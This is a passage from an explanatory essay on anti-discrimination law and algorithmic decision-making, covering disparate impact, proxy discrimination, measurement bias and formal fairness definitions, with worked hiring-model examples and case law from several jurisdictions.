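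India's Supreme Court drew on *Fraser* in *Nitisha v Union of India* (2021). In much of the army, women could serve only on short commissions until 2020, when the court ordered the army to consider them for permanent ones. The army then applied the criteria it used for men. Men had taken the medical test in their fifth or tenth year of service, but many of the women had to meet the same standard when they were considerably older. The selectors also relied on annual reports from years when women had no prospect of a permanent commission, so their superiors had little reason to grade them carefully.

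Justice Chandrachud held that these identical criteria amounted to indirect discrimination, whatever the army had intended. He told the army to assess each woman's fitness as of the year when a man would have taken the test. The annual reports are an example of measurement bias, and a promotion model trained on them would have reproduced it.

### Two theories in American law

American lawyers often discuss equality as a contest between anticlassification and antisubordination. Anticlassification is the view that decision-makers should not sort people by race or sex, whichever group would benefit. Antisubordination is the view that the law should stop practices that keep a group in a subordinate position, which can allow decision-makers to consider race or sex in order to help that group. Anticlassification is a version of formal equality, while antisubordination supports substantive and sometimes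 transformative equality.

Supporters of both theories can cite Justice Harlan's dissent from the Supreme Court's 1896 decision upholding segregated railway carriages. He wrote that there was "no caste here" and, in the next sentence, that the Constitution was "color-blind". Segregation violated both principles, so Harlan didn't have to choose between them, but a judge does when a school or employer considers race in order to reduce a racial gap.

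In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has largely chosen anticlassification. It held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, combines the two approaches. It bans disparate treatment of any individual, and since *Griggs*, courts have also applied it to neutral practices with unjustified effects.

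*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) confirmed that the ban on disparate treatment is symmetrical. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague. Her employer then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The appeals court required majority-group claimants to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". The Court did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and it did not change the law on disparate impact.

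### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order declaring a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). The order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, the president also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift orders they had already won.

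The Department of Justice (2025) issued its own rule on 10 December 2025. It removed disparate impact from the department's regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Other agencies followed in 2026:

- **June:** The Department of Transportation (2026) published a similar rule on 11 June, citing the original meaning of Title VI, constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance. Its secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department would take no action on disparate impact, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
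- **July:** The Department of Education (2026) and the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2026), announced their rules on 23 July. Both took effect at once without public comment, which ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes as unusual for a major change.
- **August:** The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also retreated, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported on 11 August.

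The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took longer to withdraw its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal bodies adopted them in 1978 to help employers check tests and other selection methods. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which flags a method if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, said on 9 June that it was unconstitutional. The EEOC then put rescinding the guidelines on its agenda for the coming year, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described as a statement of intent rather than a change in the law. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform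 Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, but still requires agencies to use job-related selection methods.

In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). On 8 December it also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that Lucas argued that the reports encourage employers to make decisions by race and sex, and that the EEOC can still subpoena the data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase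 discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. The annual reports helped investigators decide which employers to look at, while the subpoena power is useful once they have chosen one.

### What the statutes still provide

These changes do not affect every area equally, because the rule against disparate impact has different legal sources.

| Law | Covers | Source of the disparate-impact rule | Can an agency remove it? | Can private claimants use it? |
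|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The statute itself, since 1991 | No | Yes |
| Title VI | Programmes that receive federal money | Agency regulations | Yes | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2015 | No | Yes |

The retreat therefore matters most under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. If a school district suspends Black pupils at a disproportionate rate under a neutral discipline policy, their parents can now bring a Title VI claim only if they prove intent. In lending, fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in May 2026 over its changes to disparate-impact rules, ABC News reports.

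Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

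The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Private claims and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A rejected applicant can therefore still sue, but she will probably have to find the evidence and pay for experts without the EEOC's help.

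### The arguments on each side

The government makes its fullest case against disparate-impact liability in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Almost any job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears being sued has a reason to adjust its numbers by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that the government therefore may not pressure private employers to do so. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) makes the same objection.

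The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters did better than others on a New Haven fire department promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The firefighters who had expected promotion sued and won, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

The Office would keep disparate impact, but only as a way of detecting hidden intent, so an employer would be liable only where there is a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that job requirements are job-related, and would accept any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Claimants would also need strong proof of causation and specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

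Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that Title VII protects workers of every race and bans only unjustified effects, so an employer can keep any requirement the job needs unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. She describes a case the EEOC settled in 2021, in which a trucking company had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to the job, though many of them had already worked successfully as truck drivers. She thinks such claims matter even more for hiring software, which can reject large numbers of qualified people for reasons the employer can't explain.

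Opponents of the Title VI rules make a similar argument about schools. In an Associated Press story, Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that an unnecessary barrier can exclude people as effectively as open discrimination. He expects districts to keep harmful policies if they know nobody in Washington will investigate. The Education Department replies that fear of enforcement pushed schools into racial balancing.

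The government is right that the incentive exists, since New Haven threw out its exam results. But the city lost, which shows that Title VII already penalises employers who react to a disparity by discriminating. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the pressure remains. Even so, its solution goes much further than the problem requires. "Convenient" is a much weaker standard than "necessity". The employer in *Griggs* also lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

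The constitutional argument also relies on recent voting cases, including *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned a district a state had deliberately drawn by race, whereas Title VII's employment provisions are race-neutral. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* notes that the reasoning from the voting cases is untested in employment.

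The difference between the two readings would matter to the employer in the hiring example, whose records show that high scorers are qualified far more often than low scorers. On the Office's reading, that rational link would almost certainly be enough. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would have needed to validate the model, which includes checking that the recorded label measures job performance. The Office considers the EEOC's regulations on validation studies unlawful.

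### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Some states have written their own rules for software. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, covering "high-risk" systems used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and finance. The law required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and inform consumers. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact, but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination by widening a pool of applicants. The law pursued substantive equality by requiring businesses to act before anyone complained.

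Industry objected to the law, and the governor also had doubts. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 but could not agree on a revision. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law in an executive order on state AI regulation. The order suggested that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. That could happen if a company forced equal outcomes where the training records are accurate and the groups' base rates differ, but the law required reasonable care rather than equal outcomes. Where the records contain measurement bias, correcting the model can make it both fairer and more accurate.

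On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in federal court. The Justice Department intervened, and the court blocked the law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). xAI relied largely on freedom of speech. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to monitor their results by race and sex while exempting discrimination in favour of diversity. The government makes the same argument against Title VII's disparate-impact rules.

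No court had ruled on that argument when Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026. The new act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies mainly on telling people when software has influenced a decision, explaining adverse decisions and offering a chance of human review. The repeal removed the law that xAI was challenging, and federal courts normally dismiss such a challenge as moot unless the replacement causes the same harm. Federal officials still cited the old law again in a July proposal against state AI rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado's general anti-discrimination statute still applies to employers and landlords who use software.

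## Can a model meet formal equality by ignoring protected characteristics?

An employer who wants a model to satisfy formal equality can start by deleting the protected characteristic from the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. The model then cannot use an applicant's group membership itself, and two applicants who match on everything else get the same score. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close substitutes for them.

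Deleting protected characteristics rarely achieves much, because the remaining features usually carry much of the same information. It can also do harm where past decision-makers treated a group unfairly, because an engineer may need to know who belongs to that group to undo the error.

### How a model rebuilds what the engineer deleted

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another one. Suppose the employer in the hiring example deletes group membership and trains a new model on a single feature, the applicant's postcode. In group A, 80 people live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. In group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. Where people live has no bearing on how well they work, so in both districts the records show 56% of group A and 38% of group B as qualified. The model sees only the district totals:

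north: (80 × 0.56) + (20 × 0.38) = 52.4 qualified out of 100

south: (20 × 0.56) + (80 × 0.38) = 41.6 qualified out of 100

It therefore gives northerners a score of about 0.52 and southerners about 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer invites everyone from the north and nobody from the south, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The original model invited 60% and 30%, so the gap is wider even though this model has no access to anyone's group.

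The engineer could delete the postcode too, but weak clues can still reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B mention a particular sport, and that within each group, people in the north are as likely to mention it as anyone else. Then 64 people from A and 4 from B live in the north and mention the sport, so anyone with both features has a 94% chance of belonging to A. A real CV contains hundreds of such clues, and an engineer who removed them all would have little left to predict with. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain more generally in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic in the data, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association.

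Amazon's engineers ran into this problem with their recruitment tool. According to Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 report for Reuters, the tool penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. The engineers made the program neutral to the terms they had found but could not rule out that it would find others, and Amazon abandoned the project. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* points out that hiring platforms that remove gender and addresses from CVs face the same difficulty.

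*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that flags decisions favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody considered group membership. It would flag the postcode model because it invites 80% of the qualified people in A and 20% of those in B.

### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

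Deleting the column for a protected characteristic may not satisfy EU law, because the ban on direct discrimination also covers some proxies. In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch training centre and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not have reimbursed it for her sickness benefits. As *Case C-177/88 Dekker* summarises the ruling, only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination, and the financial loss did not justify it. It made no difference that no men had applied. A model that lowered the scores of pregnant applicants would also discriminate directly, even if its data had no column for sex.

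British judges apply a similar but stricter test. Eastleigh council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination. British courts now look for an "exact correspondence", which means everyone the rule disadvantages must have the characteristic, though the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The Court of Justice of the EU is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct religious discrimination, although some people wear such signs for political reasons.

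A neighbourhood never matches an ethnic group exactly, but a rule that targets a neighbourhood can still be direct discrimination if ethnicity is the reason for it. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the electricity company mounted meters out of reach only in the Roma districts of various towns. The company said it did this because of illegal connections, but it called these common knowledge and withdrew its requests for an expert report and witnesses. If it chose the districts because most residents were Roma, it discriminated directly.

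This reasoning is harder to apply to a postcode in a model. Perhaps nobody chose the postcode for a reason related to ethnicity, and the software gave it weight only because it fitted the patterns in the records. But if an engineer discovers that the postcode is useful only because it identifies a minority district, and keeps it anyway, the engineer is in a much weaker position.

### Birthplace and nationality

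In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin, though it might seem a closer one than a district. A lender had asked a Bosnian-born customer for extra proof of identity, but not his Danish-born partner, who applied for the same loan. The court described ethnic origin as a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language and culture, none of which determines it alone. It added that nobody can presume that a state has only one ethnic origin.

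The Court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about a Danish law. The law requires plans to reduce public family housing in certain poor neighbourhoods where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Similarly poor neighbourhoods with a smaller share of these residents do not need such plans. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a category that covers several ethnic origins can still have a direct link to ethnic origin, and documents from the drafting of a law can help to prove that link. The Court left the final decision to the Danish judges.

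Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* welcomes the ruling as a departure from *Jyske Finans*. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, are less satisfied, because the Court repeated that nationality or country of birth can never establish ethnic origin on its own. They call this a significant loophole, since a prejudiced decision-maker may use only a single feature, such as a surname. They are right that this part of *Jyske Finans* survives. But the Court has abandoned the idea that a rule burdening many ethnic groups does not burden any of them in particular, so a lender whose model gives lower scores to foreign-born applicants can no longer rely on that argument.

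The loophole matters for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk model to choose benefit applications for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Over many years, officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros back, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

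A claim of direct ethnic discrimination under EU law would be less certain to succeed. The directive on racial and ethnic origin does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, and a yes-or-no variable for Dutch nationality closely resembles the single criterion that the Court considers insufficient. Parents would have a better case if, for example, the model had combined nationality with their own parents' birthplaces, or if internal documents showed that officials had particular ethnic groups in mind. In Britain, the same variable could support a claim of direct race discrimination because the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

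### Do biased models discriminate directly?

American lawyers have mostly treated biased software as disparate impact, and many European writers have similarly analysed it as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this is legally mistaken, because some of the biases in widely used systems may be direct discrimination, and that it is also bad policy. The label matters to employers because they can justify indirect discrimination far more easily than direct discrimination.

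They distinguish two forms of direct discrimination. The inherent form uses a criterion that is inseparable from the characteristic, as in *Dekker*. The subjective form occurs when the characteristic influences somebody's thinking, perhaps unconsciously. A manager who unconsciously underrates women discriminates directly, and a model trained on his ratings will tend to reproduce his bias. It would be odd if the employer could justify those ratings merely because software now produces them. But judges identify subjective discrimination by inferring a person's reasons, and a model has no mental processes to examine. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which the three wrote with Hilde Weerts, leaves the subjective form aside, partly because the case law has no clear test that would apply to a machine.

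Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for the inherent form. The first, proxy capacity, is whether someone could recover the protected characteristic from the proxy. The second, proxy use, is whether the model relies on the proxy in a way that leaves a person worse off. A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use it to anyone's disadvantage.

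Capacity in the statistical sense is not enough for direct discrimination. On their reading of the cases, courts require a deterministic link between the proxy and the characteristic, and often test for it by asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the characteristic. The proxy must also have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause.

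They apply the first test to the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 census records for 48,842 Americans and which researchers often use to train models that predict income. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. The category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. These words are gendered by definition, so the link is almost certainly close enough. All 23 people born in Laos fall into the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but that is a very small sample, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would probably not accept that birthplace determines ethnic origin.

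Features can also form a proxy together. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, attendance alone does not reveal a person's sex, but attendance combined with age may. Engineers can search for such combinations by training a second model to predict the characteristic from the other features. Testing whether the original model uses a proxy is easy when they can change the proxy and run the model again, for example by removing "women's" from a CV. The test is much harder for writing style, because nobody knows exactly what the same letter would look like if a man had written it.

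Under these tests, a degree from a women's college, one of the features found in Amazon's tool, is probably close enough to sex for direct discrimination. The verb "executed", also found in the tool, is not, because plenty of women use it. Nor is the postcode in the hiring example close enough to group membership, because 20 people from group A live in the south. A rejected applicant would have to challenge the use of "executed" or the postcode as indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify. So Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth have a strong case about features that nearly define a group, but most features a model uses are less closely tied to one.

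### Accurate predictions can still be unlawful

Employers and insurers often reply that a model uses a characteristic, or a proxy for it, because it improves the predictions. EU law used to accept this argument from insurers, who could charge men and women different prices if the data showed different risks. Women tend to make fewer claims on car insurance, so they often paid less. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012.

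Sex helps to predict insurance claims, but a careful young man was paying more because of how other young men drove. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the prohibition on direct discrimination requires formal equality of treatment even where there is a true difference in risk, ability or merit.

The European Commission's guidance let insurers keep features that affect risk in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine, even if men tend to buy bigger engines. Part-time work is more doubtful because it has no obvious effect on driving. More women than men work part time, so a model without a column for sex might use it to predict fewer claims. The American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features that predict an outcome because of their link with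 the protected characteristic. In EU law, using part-time work would probably still count as indirect rather than direct discrimination, since many men also work part time.

### When an engineer needs to know the group

Formal equality restricts using a protected characteristic to treat people worse, but it does not ban knowing the characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson note that UK law contains no general prohibition on considering protected characteristics and no guidance on using them in automated decisions.

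The hiring example shows why the knowledge can be necessary. Suppose past managers underrated people from group B. In fact 50 of its 100 applicants are qualified, rather than the recorded 38, while the figure of 56 for group A is correct. The recorded gap of 18 points then has two parts:

56 − 38 = (50 − 38) + (56 − 50) = 12 + 6.

Twelve points come from measurement bias and six from a real difference in qualifications, whatever its cause. The measurement bias breaches formal equality because managers gave equally good people different ratings. Under UK law, a worker harmed by a manager's implicit bias can claim direct discrimination (Kelly-Lyth, 2023, *Algorithmic discrimination at work*).

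A model that ignores group membership will preserve the managers' error and still look accurate. If it matched every record, it would reject 12 qualified people from group B, and a better model that accepted them would appear to make 12 mistakes. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because such people have tended to get good assessments and be promoted quickly. Its "accuracy" measures how well it agrees with managers who may be biased.

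The employer also cannot easily correct the records without looking at the groups. The records list 106 people as unqualified, 44 from A and 62 from B. If the employer knew that 12 of them were qualified, but not that all 12 came from B, it might spread the correction evenly. That would add about 5 people to A's qualified total and 7 to B's, giving 61 for A and 45 for B. The gap would shrink only from 18 points to 16, and the employer would have credited 5 people from A with qualifications they do not have. Correcting only B's records would give 56 for A and 50 for B.

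Correcting the 12 points serves formal equality. The remaining six points do not breach it, although substantive equality would require the employer to ask how they arose. *The Neutrality Fallacy*, by Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), similarly argues that fixing measurement bias often prevents discrimination, though a court might still have to decide whether a correction amounts to preferential treatment.

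The main practical difficulty is discovering that the split is 12 and 6. The employer needs evidence that does not come from the same managers, such as a work test that assessors mark without knowing who took it. If every applicant can take the test, the employer can replace each applicant's old rating with a test result, and needs group membership only to discover the bias.

### The health-cost study

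*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found large-scale measurement bias in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the white average of 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs fairly well for both groups, but Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The researchers estimated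 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%. This did not require adding race to the model or giving anyone points for it, but the researchers needed data on patients' race to find the problem.

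Later work supports the idea that the choice of label matters. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied knee X-rays. Black patients reported more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors had graded as equally severe. The researchers trained a model to predict the pain patients reported instead of the doctors' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the model's scores for 43%, so the X-rays contained signs of damage that the usual grading missed.

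Sometimes the problem is in the inputs, and a better label does not fix it. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied bowel cancer in nearly 78,000 adults. Family history predicted the disease better for white people than for Black people, probably because the information recorded about Black families was less reliable. A model that did not use race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

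This is the opposite of the result in *Test-Achats*, where insurers had to stop taking sex into account. The results differ largely because a high cancer risk leads to an offer of screening, while a high accident risk leads to a higher premium. Zink and her colleagues were also correcting for poor data, whereas the insurers relied on a real difference between the sexes. But screening places may be scarce, and a white patient who lost one because of the adjustment might not accept that the cases differ.

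### Two formulas for treating like cases alike

Dwork and colleagues (2012) gave Aristotle's rule a mathematical form in *Fairness through awareness*. Their condition, called individual fairness, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to x's possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task. In hiring, D can be the difference between their chances of an interview. If d is 0.05, those chances may differ by at most five percentage points, and if d is 0, they must be equal.

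The normative choice is how to define d. If the employer measures distance by managers' ratings, an underrated applicant from group B counts as different from an equally able applicant from group A, and the model may treat them differently. If the employer uses the results of a fair work test instead, the two applicants count as alike. Westen's objection therefore applies to the formula as much as to the original rule. Dwork and her colleagues took d as given and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. A model that rejects everyone also satisfies the condition, whatever d is.

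Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual fairness*, compare each person with herself in a world where she belongs to another group. Write G for group membership, X for her other recorded features, U for background factors that do not depend on her group, and Ŷ for the model's prediction. For an applicant from group B with features x, the condition is that for every outcome y,

P(Ŷ<sub>G←B</sub>(U) = y | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ<sub>G←A</sub>(U) = y | X = x, G = B).

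The arrow means "set to". The engineer first estimates U from the applicant's real features, then changes the applicant's group from B to A, works out which of her features would have changed as a result, and runs the model again. The prediction should have the same probabilities as before.

Suppose managers take two points off the rating of everyone in group B, and the employer interviews people rated at least 6. An applicant from B with a skill level of 7 is rated 5 and gets no interview, but in group A she would have been rated 7 and interviewed. A model that uses the raw rating therefore fails the condition. A model can pass by adding the two points back, but only if it has her group as an input.

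The normative choice in this formula is what to include in the causal diagram, which shows what group membership affects. Suppose group B's schools were also worse, and this explains the six-point difference in qualifications. If the diagram has an arrow from group to schooling, the counterfactual applicant went to a better school and has more skill, so the model has to compensate for that as well. If the engineer leaves the arrow out, or uses a later version of the method to treat that causal path as fair, the model corrects only the managers' error. The formula can therefore require a correction of 12 points, which is formal equality, or of all 18, which is close to substantive equality.

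Some critics reject such comparisons. Nobody can change a person's ethnic origin and observe the result, and ethnic origin shapes so much of a life that it may make little sense to imagine changing it while holding the rest constant. Supporters reply that anyone who draws a diagram has to state which causes of a disadvantage they consider unfair. Courts can't easily dismiss the method, since they already use hypothetical comparators.

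In 2020 an Italian court in Bologna examined the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders, who could lose points for missing a shift they had booked. *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm* reports that the company ran a simulation to protect the scores of riders who had an accident at work or could not use the platform because of a fault. It made no such adjustment for riders who were ill or on strike. The court found the system discriminatory and regarded its disregard of illness and strikes as a deliberate choice rather than a technical limitation.

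## Can a statistic show indirect discrimination?

The Bologna court could read Deliveroo's rules and see that they would penalise strikers. An applicant rejected by a machine-learning model rarely has such a rule to point to, so she has to argue from the model's results. In the hiring example, she would start by pointing out that the employer invited 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The employer may have to justify a gap like this, but the gap alone does not establish whether it broke the law.

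### From the practice to the justification

To claim indirect discrimination in EU law, the claimant must first identify a neutral practice and a protected group, and then show that the practice puts that group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people in a similar situation. The burden of proof then moves to the employer, who can dispute the disadvantage or justify the practice.

*Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) followed these steps. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked for the German department store Bilka for 15 years, the last few part time. The store refused her a company pension because part-timers qualified only after 15 years of full-time work. She argued that this condition disadvantaged women, who were more likely to work part time. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell), Bilka replied that women received 81.3% of its pensions although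 they made up only 72% of its staff.

The Court of Justice held that the exclusion was unlawful if it affected far more women than men, unless Bilka could show that it met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary to meet that need. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers avoided working late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court left German judges to decide whether this reason met the test. It added that employers do not have to design pension schemes around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities. Fredman's version of substantive equality would demand considerably more of employers.

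Bilka's figures described the whole pension scheme, but the claim concerned one condition within it. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency used a written test that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that the final promotion figures were no defence, because the people who failed the test never reached the later stage. By the same reasoning, an employer can't defend a model that screens out more of one group by showing that later interviews balanced the totals.

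The shift in the burden of proof is particularly useful when only the employer understands the practice. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid supplements under a system its workers could not understand, and men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court of Justice held that the company had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An opaque scoring model puts applicants in much the same position. Applicants still need some figures before the burden shifts, and in *Meister* (2012) the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer.

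### Whom to compare, and how large a gap is enough

Which people to count depends on how widely the practice applies. The Court of Justice has rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. With hiring software, the relevant people could be everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, or everyone who was qualified.

This choice changes the result. In the hiring example, group B's invitation rate is half of group A's among all applicants. Among applicants recorded as qualified, the employer invited 48 of 56 from A (86%) and 24 of 38 from B (63%), so the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.74. But a court that makes the second comparison accepts the employer's own records of who is qualified.

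In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two British women challenged a rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the government introduced the rule, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet it with the same proportions for women. The judges did not think the difference was considerable on the face of it, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap was persistent enough, and then accepted the government's justification.

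The same gap can look small or fairly large, depending on the ratio used. Women were 89% as likely as men to qualify (68.9 ÷ 77.4), but 38% more likely to be excluded (31.1 ÷ 22.6). The Court has never said which ratio is decisive or set a fixed threshold for either. It has instead used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far greater number".

When the Court gives numbers, it often looks only at who makes up the disadvantaged group. It has found enough evidence where women were 80%, 87% or 89% of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that 60% would probably be too low. Wachter and colleagues call this approach negative dominance, because the protected group must form a majority of those who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. It works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose the employer in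 the hiring example had 100 applicants from group A and only 10 from group B, and invited 60% and 30% of them as before. It would reject 40 people from A and 7 from B. Group B would make up only 15% of the rejected applicants, even though its members were still half as likely as members of group A to get an interview.

Judges sometimes need no statistics. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was two centimetres shorter than the Greek police academy's minimum of 1.70 metres. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted the Greek court's finding that the rule excluded far more women than men, and concentrated on whether the rule was justified. It observed that some police work needs little physical strength, that strength does not depend on height, and that Greece had previously set a lower minimum for women.

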